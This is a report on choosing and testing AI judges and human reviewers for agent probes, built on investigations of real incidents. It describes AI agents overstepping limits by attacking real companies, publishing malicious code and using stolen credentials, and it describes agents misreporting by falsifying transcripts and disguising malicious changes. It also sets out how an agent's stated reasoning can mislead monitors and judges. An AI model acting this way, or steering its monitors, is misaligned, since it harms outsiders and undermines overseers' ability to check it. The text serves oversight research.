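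For each of twelve types of behaviour, the investigators had Sol go through every transcript, list the most relevant entries and rate their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents then studied these entries and wrote well over a thousand pages of findings, which the investigators could check only in part.

METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive.

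The investigators then asked another analysis agent to review the case, and its review moved the verdict further from their own view. The second agent suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change and the attacker might have believed that the project's owner had approved it too.

METR did not notice any lies in Sol's analysis and had no specific evidence that Sol had played down the deception on purpose. But the investigators were not confident they would have detected lies. They also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents working together might make Sol more inclined to side with the agents.

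It is hard to know whether Sol's part in the attack mattered. A model that had nothing to do with the incident might also take an agent's explanations at face value. To find out, the investigators would have needed to give the same transcripts to several models and compare the results with careful human readings.

Some of the other errors were unrelated to leniency. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but reading everything by hand would have been impossible in the time available. Better instructions improved the models' work somewhat.

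The wording of the question made a large difference. An early search for deception missed the actions that agents had falsified in their own transcripts. The investigators found some of these in follow-up work, then searched separately for tampering and found many more. A judge asked whether a purchasing probe "caused any problems" may likewise miss an email that it would find if asked to list every message sent.

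METR tested one part of the analysis against known answers. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators and their analysis agents estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They then hid about 139,000 of the known times, one by one, and estimated each from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds.

But the known times tended to occur close together, where estimating is easy. Where they were sparse, an estimate could be hours off. So METR also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, half of them between the known times, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes. A test of a model judge likewise covers only easy cases if they all come from short, tidy transcripts.

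### A procedure for choosing and testing a judge

A company that wants a model to judge its probes could proceed as follows.

1. Let programs settle every question they can, and give their results to the model as evidence. The model then has fewer questions to answer, and the company has fewer to test.

2. Find models that can read all the evidence. Wang and colleagues needed to send hundreds of screenshots in one request, and only OpenAI's models accepted them. Cost is rarely the obstacle. Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250 with the largest model and about $15 with the smallest, both at their highest reasoning setting, while human annotators needed 5 to 20 hours for each task. The company should leave out the model that carried out the probe if a comparable one is available.

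3. Write one plain set of instructions for each verdict. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of instructing models to grade essays, biology answers and other open-ended texts. A single rubric worked best and reduced the grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with a basic grader. Splitting the criteria into many smaller judgments did worse. The study did not cover agents' actions, so the company should treat this as a starting point.

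4. Collect real probes and have people label them using the full evidence, including word from anyone affected. Harmful ones will be rare, so add planted cases. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, describes a simple method: take a correct run and damage it in a known way, so that nobody has to label the result. The nine types of damage include changing a value, removing a step, falsifying a result and padding the run with repeated steps. The last is a useful check on whether the judge prefers longer records.

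5. Adapt the planted cases to the harm that the company fears. For the purchasing probe, the testers could add an outgoing email to the mail log, change an order from 2,600 to 26,000 euros or insert a payment that somebody later reversed. In some cases the agent's report should deny the damage. In others the testers should remove part of the log, where the right verdict is "not established". They should keep the undamaged version of every run and mix both into the test.

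6. Decide what results would be acceptable before running the test. The company might require that the judge miss no serious harm in 60 planted cases and wrongly flag at most 5% of the clean runs. It should use some cases to improve the instructions and keep the rest for the final test, or the instructions may end up fitting the examples.

7. Count a planted case as caught only if the judge identifies the actual damage. A judge that flags the changed order because it dislikes the agent's tone has not found anything. Report missed cases and false alarms separately for each type of harm, since a good average can hide a type that the judge always misses.

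8. Add another judge only if it catches planted cases that the first one missed. If both miss the same ones, a new program check or a new source of evidence will probably help more.

9. Repeat the test whenever the model, its instructions or the format of the logs changes. Between tests, the company can slip a few planted cases into the judge's ordinary work to see whether it still catches them.

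The number of harmful test cases matters more than the total. If a judge catches 16 of 20 harmful cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92% (a 95% confidence interval). Adding 1,000 harmless runs would improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate but would not narrow this range. If the judge catches all of 60 planted cases, the company can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 5% of cases like them.

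Testers can plant only the kinds of damage they have thought of, so real harm may differ from the planted cases. People therefore still need to recheck some of the probes the judge has cleared.

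## Whether the judge should read the agent's reasoning

A company that has chosen a model judge must decide whether to show it the whole transcript, including the agent's stated reasoning, or only the instructions, actions and results. The reasoning may reveal a plan or a mistake that the actions don't. But it also presents the run as the agent saw it, and a judge that reads it may come to share the agent's view.

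### Anthropic's test on three incidents

Anthropic tried one of its monitors on the transcripts of three of its summer incidents. The monitor is a model judge built on Claude Opus 4.8, followed by a second filter. It works offline, so it reads transcripts afterwards and doesn't block actions. It is mainly meant to catch sabotage, but Anthropic also wants it to catch unusually reckless behaviour.

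| Run | Monitor reads the stated reasoning | Monitor does not read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, which published a malicious package | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions |
| Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | No figure |
| Research model, which broke into an outsider's system | Flags the incident | Probably misses the incident |

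The first and third results are opposite because the evidence of harm was in different places. In Mythos 5's case, it was in the actions, which included publishing malicious code and using leaked credentials. Its reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated, which convinced the monitor that the exercise permitted all this. Without the reasoning, the monitor had only the actions to judge.

The research model's actions looked fairly ordinary for a hacking exercise. The monitor could flag the harm only because the model noticed it and described it in its reasoning.

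Anthropic found a similar pattern with auto mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code in which a model approves or blocks each action before it runs. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning or the results of its actions. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low partly because the auto mode model is instructed not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise.

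The jump from 1% to 50% is good evidence that the reasoning swayed the monitor, but weak evidence that the monitor is accurate without it. A judge can flag much of a harmful run without recognising the harm. Anthropic's classifiers for hacking flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts, including many from before the models had reached the internet. Without the reasoning, the offline monitor might also flag a lot of permitted hacking, and Anthropic gives no flag rate for harmless runs.

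### Experiments that change only the reasoning

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of the reasoning. The researchers took 800 runs of agents doing tasks on websites. They rewrote the stated reasoning but kept every action and screenshot. Nine models then judged whether the agent had completed its task.

The most effective way of rewriting the agent's reasoning raised the share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed as successes by 20 to 30 percentage points. For o4-mini, one kind of rewriting added only 7.5 points, but that more than doubled its error rate. In one run, an agent looking for a hotel from March 30 selected March 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged the mistake when given the original reasoning but passed the run when given the rewritten version, although the input still included the wrong click.

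Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning helped only partly. For GPT-4o, it cut the increase from 27 points to 18. Removing the reasoning prevents this manipulation, but many judges then recognised fewer of the successful runs, with a drop of about 13 points for o4-mini. The researchers think judges misread some actions when they don't know what the agent was trying to do.

These judges were older models, and they were judging success, not harm. But an agent's reasoning can have this effect even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when there was no explanation and 29.7% when there was a plain one. Deliberately persuasive explanations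 didn't lower that rate further.

The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. So the explanations mostly made them more lenient toward both correct and wrong answers, without clearly changing how well they could tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a company that looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the change. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

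A more capable judge may be less easily misled by the agent's reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, rewarded a small model for behaviour such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it instructions that forbade the behaviour. The model increasingly broke the instructions while arguing in its reasoning that it was following them. As training went on, a monitor of the same size that read the reasoning approved more and more answers that it had correctly flagged when it saw only the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, was misled in at most two of about 60 cases.

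Companies often use small models as monitors because they are fast and cheap, and pass only suspicious cases to a stronger model. Howe and Carroll point out that this fails if the agent's reasoning leads the small model to approve a case it should have flagged, because the case then never reaches the stronger model. A company that screens its probes this way should therefore withhold the agent's reasoning from the small model.

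### What the reasoning can add

The reasoning can reveal intentions that the agent never acted on. The purchasing agent might have considered placing its orders in the live system and dropped the idea only because it had no login. The logs would contain no sign of this, and the agent would still be in scope because it attempted nothing. But the managers would want to know about it before they authorised another probe.

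Anthropic describes monitoring an agent's actions and monitoring its reasoning as complementary, because the first can catch a model that hides its reasoning and the second can catch bad intent behind actions that look harmless. The practices Anthropic set for outside testers in August therefore call for a monitor that covers a model's thinking, actions and network activity.

The reasoning is less certain to contain the real cause of an action. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied models that received a hint about the answer to a question and then justified the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents under pressure to finish a task still explain themselves fluently but reveal less about how they actually decided. Howe and Carroll add that even an honest record can mislead, because a model may sincerely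 follow an argument that was biased from the start.

In some cases, though, the agent's reasoning clearly affects what it does. Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped. The model backed off in every replay when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, in 14% of replays with a neutral opening, and in none with a statement that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5, by contrast, mostly carried on even after it acknowledged that the internet might be real. A judge can't tell from the text alone whether a model's reasoning affects its actions.

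The reasoning is also less informative if training has shaped it to please a judge. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real thinking. A company that trains its own agents should therefore keep any verdict based on the reasoning out of the reward.

### Which verdicts need it

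A judge can often reach the boundary, harm and scope verdicts without reading the agent's reasoning. To assign blame, the judge must also decide why the agent exceeded its scope or caused harm, and who or what has to change as a result.

| Question | Can the judge usually answer it without the reasoning? | What the reasoning may add |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Yes, from the system's responses and the comparison order | Another explanation of the result, which someone can test |
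| Harm | Yes, if the records cover every affected system | Harm that only the agent noticed |
| Scope | Yes, from the written authorisation and a full list of actions | A document missing from the judge's file |
| Blame | No | What the agent noticed, believed and intended |

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both attacked real companies, so a judge that checks only whether an agent stayed in scope could treat the two runs alike. But Opus 4.7 assumed it had permission, so clearer limits would probably have stopped it, whereas with Mythos 5 more of the correction needs to be made to the model itself.

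Anthropic found that the early version of Opus 4.6 that broke into an outsider's machine treated the attacks as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and never described its surroundings as simulated. It raised the possibility that a machine belonged to somebody unconnected with the exercise in about 1% of passages, and never asked whether it had permission. This looks like carelessness, but a judge would have had little basis for saying so without reading the reasoning.

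The agent's reasoning is not enough to determine blame. Anthropic relied on Claude's reasoning in July and now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

### A two-pass procedure

These results suggest that a judge should first decide what it can from the records and only then read the agent's reasoning. The procedure below is a proposal based on this evidence, not an established practice.

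1. Prepare two files. The first contains the rule sheet, the agent's actions, the results and the separately held records. The second contains all of this plus the stated reasoning and the self-report.
2. Have a judge give the boundary, harm and scope verdicts from the first file, naming the record that supports each one. Store these verdicts where nobody can edit them.
3. In a new conversation, give a judge the second file but not the first verdicts. It answers the same three questions, lists every admission, plan and belief in the reasoning that bears on them, and gives a view on blame.
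4. Have a program compare the two sets of verdicts. If the second is stricter, somebody checks the new lead. If it is more lenient, the first verdict stands unless the second judge can explain the change by naming a record that supports it.
5. If that record was missing from the first file, add it and have a fresh judge decide again, still without the reasoning.

When the agent's reasoning is withheld from the judge, the software that prepares the files should remove it, since a judge may not be able to ignore text it has already read. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) takes this approach when comparing judges that see different evidence. The judges' instructions mention what is missing, but their tools block access to it.

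The second judge doesn't see the first verdicts because they could sway it too. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to check an agent's work, then added a false note saying that an expert had reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts. When the two Claude judges gave in to the note, they had usually found the right answer first.

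A one-line warning against trusting earlier verdicts reduced these reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it also reduced how often the note corrected a wrong verdict, from 30% to 12%. Notes attributed to another model had a substantial effect, though a smaller one than notes attributed to an expert. Hiding the first verdict avoids the problem, and the program can still compare the two verdicts.

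In the purchasing probe, the first judge finds the boundary result inconclusive, the harm serious and the agent within scope. It bases the harm verdict on the mail log and the supplier's answer. The second judge's file contains a line of the agent's reasoning from just before the second order: "This is a test copy, so any message it sends will go nowhere." The second judge accepts this and rates the harm as "none".

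The program reports that the second verdict is more lenient. When the company asks for a supporting record, the judge can cite only the agent's own sentence, which the mail log contradicts. The harm is still serious, but the sentence helps in deciding blame because it suggests that the agent, like the managers, thought the copy was closed off. The company should first correct how it makes copies, and has less reason to change the agent.

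A change to a more lenient verdict can also be right. For example, the first judge might rule that the agent went out of scope because it logged in at an address that isn't on the rule sheet. The agent's reasoning, however, mentions an amended sheet with a new address. The auditor looks for it and finds that the manager signed the amendment before the probe, with the auditor's agreement, but somebody put the old version in the file. A fresh judge then finds the agent within scope because of the amended sheet, which the auditor found by following up on the agent's reasoning.

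If the agent instead mentions in its reasoning that it placed and cancelled a third order, somebody should check the copy's database for that order before changing the scope verdict.

Even with the stated reasoning removed, the record may contain other text the agent wrote, such as a reassuring comment in an order's description field. An agent in the Hugging Face attack similarly gave a malicious change a harmless-looking description. The first judge needs to see such text because writing it was an action, but the software can label it as written by the agent.

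Results carry a similar risk, since a web page or file may contain text meant to manipulate whoever reads it. Auto mode leaves out results mainly for this reason. It can work without them because it judges actions before they run, whereas a judge of harm has to know what happened.

The first pass will make mistakes even without the reasoning. Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Leaving out the user's messages caught more dangerous actions but also blocked things users had plainly asked for. The first judge therefore needs the rule sheet, and will have to guess less about consent if the sheet states more precisely what the agent may do.

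Cai and colleagues provide the closest evidence for judging before reading an argument. They told ten judges to answer the question themselves before assessing someone else's answer, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% on average, though the benefit varied between judges. A company should therefore run both passes on its planted cases and count how often the second pass corrects a wrong verdict or overturns a right one. If the lenient changes are nearly always wrong, the company can ignore them and use the second pass only to find new leads and assign blame.

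## Which cases a human should decide

People can read only a small share of the transcripts that agents produce. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three full-time professionals checked a model judge's verdicts at an average of one task an hour, for at most eight hours a day. At that speed, one person would need about 80 years to check the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July 2026.

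### Anthropic's searches

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been closed. AI agents did much of the searching. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs. The two affected companies it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could not count on victims to report incidents the search had missed.

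In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that the search had missed a set from environments that also had internet access. That set included a fourth incident, from January. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model used a password it had found to become administrator of an outsider's machine, then collected more credentials, viewed one person's personal information and changed system settings.

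Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first filter checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and kept 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe.

Finding the known incidents again is a useful but weak check. A search that finds each such incident only half the time would still find all four once in 16 attempts. Anthropic also knew about those incidents when it ran the wider search, so the search may be better at finding them than at finding something new.

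### Wrong verdicts and missing cases

The fourth incident escaped notice in July because its transcript never reached the judge, so neither a better model nor a person rechecking the model's verdicts would have helped.

A company has to count its probes from a source independent of the judge's files to find missing cases. The purchasing company could compare its signed authorisations and the agent's login records with its list of verdicts. If it has 1,000 authorisations and 960 verdicts, 40 probes have no verdict. Anthropic found its missing set only because it was preparing files for another purpose.

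A judge's test results also overstate the share of harmful probes the company catches if some never reach the judge. If 90% of harmful probes reach the judge and it catches 80% of those, the company catches 72% overall. A test with planted cases would still give 80%, because every planted case reaches the judge.

### When to send a case to a person

A person should review every probe that the model judge flags. The company should also send a probe to a person, whatever the model's verdict, in the following cases.

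| Reason | Example in the purchasing company | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside may have suffered harm | A message left the copy | Call the recipient and agree on a remedy |
| The judges disagree | One judge rates the harm "none", another "serious" | Look for the record that would settle it |
| Evidence is missing | The mail log has a gap during the probe | Find another source, or keep the verdict at "not established" |
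| The scope is unclear | The agent used an old test account that the rule sheet does not mention | Apply the sheet as written and have the wording corrected |
| An effect is irreversible | The agent deleted records that had no backup | Stop further probes and limit the damage |

Programs can apply most of these rules with little computation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 355,942 actions by coding agents in real projects. Only 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A person could review all of them, but a list of commands would not include an ordinary-looking email that makes a supplier ship goods.

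When an action can't be undone, a person should ideally decide before the agent acts. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in its own study.

Disagreement between judges is another sign that a human should decide a case. The two judges that Prasad and colleagues used disagreed on 81 of 1,258 runs, and 57 of those came from the one task where the evidence was hard to interpret. A person would have had to read only about 6% of the runs to settle the disagreements. The other rules still apply to cases where the judges agree.

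When a probe harms outsiders, a person with some authority should judge the outcome, because the company may have to pay compensation or deal with the police. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who heads a security company, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent files a criminal complaint.

### Who the person should not be

The reviewer should not be the owner of the probe, and the same is true of the person who answers for a model's verdict. The administrator who made the copy should not be the reviewer either, because they have a reason to overlook the mail server.

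Someone whose deadline depends on the verdict is also a poor choice, even if they are honest. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described skipping reviews under time pressure. One AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described being "more mindless" when rushing, and accepting lower quality just to get the work done. For example, if a new purchasing system cannot launch until the probe has passed, nobody on the launch team should decide whether it passed.

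In a small company, two teams could review each other's probes. They might become lenient with each other over time, so an occasional review by a third team would help.

### How many cleared probes to check

In the earlier example of 1,000 probes, the model judge flagged 65 and cleared 935, and 4 of the cleared ones had done harm. Suppose a person reviews all 65 flagged probes and a random 100 of the cleared ones. The sample misses all four harmful probes if each of them is among the 835 that the person doesn't check. The probability of this is

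(835 × 834 × 833 × 832) / (935 × 934 × 933 × 932) ≈ 0.64.

So the reviewer will probably find nothing wrong, but that is weak evidence that the judge has missed nothing. If a share p of the cleared probes did harm, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the reviewer finds no misses in a sample of 100, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the cleared probes did harm.

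Three percent of 935 is 28 probes. The judge caught 16 harmful probes, so even with a clean sample, it could have missed 28 of 44, or nearly two thirds. The reviewer would need to check about 490 cleared probes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four actual misses.

A reviewer can work more efficiently by sampling more heavily where harm is more likely. Suppose 150 of the cleared probes made some connection outside the copy, and three of the four harmful ones are among them. If the reviewer checks 80 of these 150 and 20 of the other 785, the chance of finding at least one harmful probe rises from 36% to about 90%, for the same amount of work. The company still needs the 20 to learn about harm that leaves no trace in the network records. It should report the two groups separately, because the combined sample no longer represents all the cleared probes.

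The company can also combine samples over time. If it repeats the simple random sample for five similar batches of 1,000 probes, the chance of never finding a miss falls to about 10%. Five samples without a miss would lower the 3% limit to 0.6%, as long as the judge, its instructions and the kinds of probe stay the same.

### What human reviewers miss

The rule of three assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful probe in the sample. Dissanayake and colleagues tested a similar ability by having 36 participants oversee a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a hidden fault and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling highly confident, because they misread evidence of the fault or ran generic checks that could not reveal it.

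The purchasing email is a hidden fault of this kind, because the copy displayed no error. A reviewer could confirm that both orders exist and that the agent stopped on time without checking whether anything left the copy. The reviewer's instructions, like a model judge's, should therefore include the specific test of listing every outgoing connection and contacting whoever received it.

Reviewers of cleared probes also have little to keep them alert. In the simple random sample, a reviewer can expect 0.4 harmful probes in every 100. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI system's work at first, then no longer paying attention once it seemed to be doing well.

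The company can mix a few planted harmful probes into the reviewer's files, as it does for the model judge. This gives the reviewer something to find and lets the company measure how often they catch it. If the reviewer catches only half of the planted probes, the upper limit on the rate of harmful probes, based on a clean sample of 100, doubles from about 3% to about 6%.

Fatigue makes reviewers worse within a single session. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected the agent's commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

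Adding the testers to auto mode would hardly have helped, because they stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for reviews of finished probes. The testers were answering brief requests in a made-up project, whereas a reviewer can spend an hour on one file. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But its users show a similar pattern in real work, approving 97% of requests to run a command and rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Some of those rejections must be a matter of taste, but people seem to examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones.

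*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

### Deferring to the model

A reviewer who sees the model's verdict may simply accept it because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its bad advice. A biased reviewer would therefore pass harmful probes that the model judge had cleared and confirm some of its false alarms. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the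 task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It also lists known remedies. Reviewers should reach their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, and give a written reason whether or not they agree with it. Their workload should leave them time to think, and someone should audit a sample of the cases in which they agreed with the AI.

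The company should eventually show the reviewer the model's verdict, because the model will sometimes notice what the person missed. Brown and colleagues warn that model judges can also miss things when they ignore earlier verdicts. As in the two-pass procedure for model judges, the reviewer can write down a verdict before seeing the model's, and later change it only if a record supports the change. The company can then count how often the model corrected the reviewer and how often it misled them.

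A model's draft saves time, but people who work from it can't judge the run before seeing the model's view. *Failure as a Process* (2026) needed labels for 1,794 agent runs with more than 63,000 steps, and the researchers considered purely manual labeling too expensive. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, then two people independently reviewed each complete run and decided every label. Reading the whole run limits the effect of a bad draft, but the reviewers may still have started from its conclusions. A company could accept that risk for routine labels and avoid it for probes that may have harmed outsiders.

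### Reading a summary instead of the log

Reviewers short on time tend to read a summary, often one the agent wrote. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, across 5,851 real coding sessions, the agent's final report mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

A summary has to leave things out, so these figures don't prove that the reports were bad. But the reports covered about the same share of the agent's actions whether or not a person later had to correct its work, so a reviewer cannot assume that a fuller report means a safer session.

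Asking a second model to check the summary may not solve this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, decide whether the log supported the agents' claims, and coded 99 of the claims by hand. The model accepted 37 of the 63 that the human coder found unsupported, so the researchers drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

A better display can help, though the evidence is mixed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a screen that restates what the user wanted, sets out the combined consequences of the agent's actions and lets the reviewer check each claim. Reviewers who used it decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions than those who had the same evidence as a log, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using a new interface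 found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

The purchasing company could put "one message left the copy at 10:42" at the top of the reviewer's file, with a link to the line in the network record. The statement "no side effects" would have no such line to link to, so the reviewer would have to treat it as an unchecked claim.

### When reviewers disagree

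Two careful people can also reach different verdicts on the same evidence. For *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from real agent sessions, two annotators scored 84 responses from 0 to 5, where 4 or more counted as a pass. They agreed on pass or fail in 81.0% of cases, but they passed only 16.7% of the responses on average, so someone who failed every response would have agreed with them slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.31.

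The wording of the scoring rules was part of the problem. The annotators complained 21 times that the boundary between neighbouring scores was unclear. The purchasing company's 100-euro line between minor and serious harm avoids this kind of dispute.

People agree much more when they have a correct answer to compare with. In *SWE-Cycle*, the annotators had a reference solution and the logs. A second researcher rechecked 48 cases without seeing the first result and found one discrepancy. Questions about blame will remain harder to agree on. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and what the evidence showed.

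A second reviewer is the usual remedy, with a third for disputes. Do and colleagues used three people for every run, but on a yes-or-no question the company gets the same verdict with less work if it calls in the third person only when the first two disagree, since the third vote cannot otherwise change the result. If each reviewer is wrong in a share e of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

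3e² − 2e³

of cases. With e = 20%, this is about 10%. As with model judges, shared blind spots make the improvement smaller.

The table gives the total reviewing time for the 1,000 probes, at one hour per review. The figures are based on two reviewers disagreeing on 19% of cases, as the annotators for *TraceDance* did.

| Arrangement | Hours |
|---|---|
| One reviewer for the 65 flagged probes and 100 cleared ones | 165 |
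| Two reviewers for the flagged probes, a third for disputes, and one reviewer for the cleared ones | about 242 |
| Two reviewers for all 165, and a third for disputes | about 361 |
| One reviewer for all 1,000 probes | 1,000 |

The second arrangement seems the most sensible, with a second reviewer for any cleared probe that meets an escalation rule. Many false alarms will take much less than an hour, but a case that requires calls to a supplier may take longer.

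The choice of model judge also affects these hours. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 1,000 probes, the difference would be 96 hours, so a company should compare judges by how much human review they require as well as by their accuracy.

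### Whether a model could replace the reviewer

The case for using fewer people is fairly strong for some labels. In the *TraceDance* comparison, a panel of three models agreed with the annotators 81.0% of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and had a higher kappa (0.40). In *PreAct-Bench* (2026), people judging whether agents' runs were unethical agreed more with GPT-5-mini's labels than with each other.

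Random human error could produce this result. If two people each make random mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no cases, they will agree with each other 82% of the time, but each will agree with a perfect judge 90% of the time. The model may therefore be more consistent than a single annotator. In *PreAct-Bench*, some annotators performed far worse than others, and a company would hopefully replace them.

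The *TraceDance* panel, however, was more lenient than people. Its average score was 2.46, compared with 1.68 for people, who gave the lowest possible score much more often. If the panel judged harm as leniently, it would clear probes that people would not.

After checking a model for leniency, a company could reasonably let it replace the second reviewer for routine labels, such as whether an agent's report matches its log. The model cannot replace that reviewer in escalated cases, because a matching label is of little use when the evidence is incomplete.

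## When the organisation that ran the probe also judges it

The auditor and the reviewers in the purchasing example all work for the company whose agent they are judging, and the company chose the model judge too. Even if none of them took part in the probe, their company stands to lose from an adverse verdict. If the auditor calls the harm serious, the company has to apologise to the supplier, pay for the return and perhaps stop using the agent. The company's interests can affect the audit even if nobody threatens the auditor, because senior managers decide how many hours the auditor gets and which findings outsiders hear about.

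An AI developer has much more to lose, since the verdict may concern the product it sells. The verdict can affect when the developer releases a model, what governments demand and how investors value the company. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing a public share offering that could be the biggest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

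### Anthropic's revised verdict

On July 30, a week after it began searching its transcripts, Anthropic gave its first verdict on three of its incidents. It believed they were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but added that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and it thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated.

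The distinction matters commercially because an operational failure lies in the test set-up and can be fixed by closing a network connection, while an alignment failure lies in the model, which may behave the same way for a customer. The milder verdict of operational failure also put part of the blame on the outside partner that had built the environments, although Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

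Anthropic made a similar claim in a letter to the US Congress and later walked it back, according to criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better.

In September, Anthropic changed its verdict and attributed the models' behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, and reckless persistence with the task even when this could cause harm. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In July, it had also been somewhat reassured that the research model stopped once it recognised a real company. But the model carried on attacking in most of the later replays, which suggested that it had stopped by luck.

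It is hard to say whether self-interest contributed to the July verdict. Anthropic explains that it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and the models' stated reasoning was the easiest evidence to read in a week. But the mistake favoured the company, and Anthropic could have published the facts just as quickly while calling the cause "not established".

The correction counts in favour of internal review. METR had published nothing about these incidents, so Anthropic was not responding to an outside verdict. It could also replay the runs with altered evidence and examine the models' internal states, which most outsiders could not do. It released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

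Still, Anthropic did this work knowing that outsiders would probably check it. It had announced its talks with METR in the July report, and it found the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR. Expecting an outside check may have made Anthropic's internal review more thorough, although nobody can tell by how much.

Both organisations that investigated the AISI incident had something to lose, because AISI had run the test and Anthropic had made the model. They published separate investigations on October 23. Anthropic describes AISI's report as independent, and AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it was investigating its own test.

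Each had a reason to blame the other, but Anthropic's results reflected badly on its own model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack on the GitHub project in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Such findings are more credible because they go against the interest of the organisation that publishes them.

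### The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI

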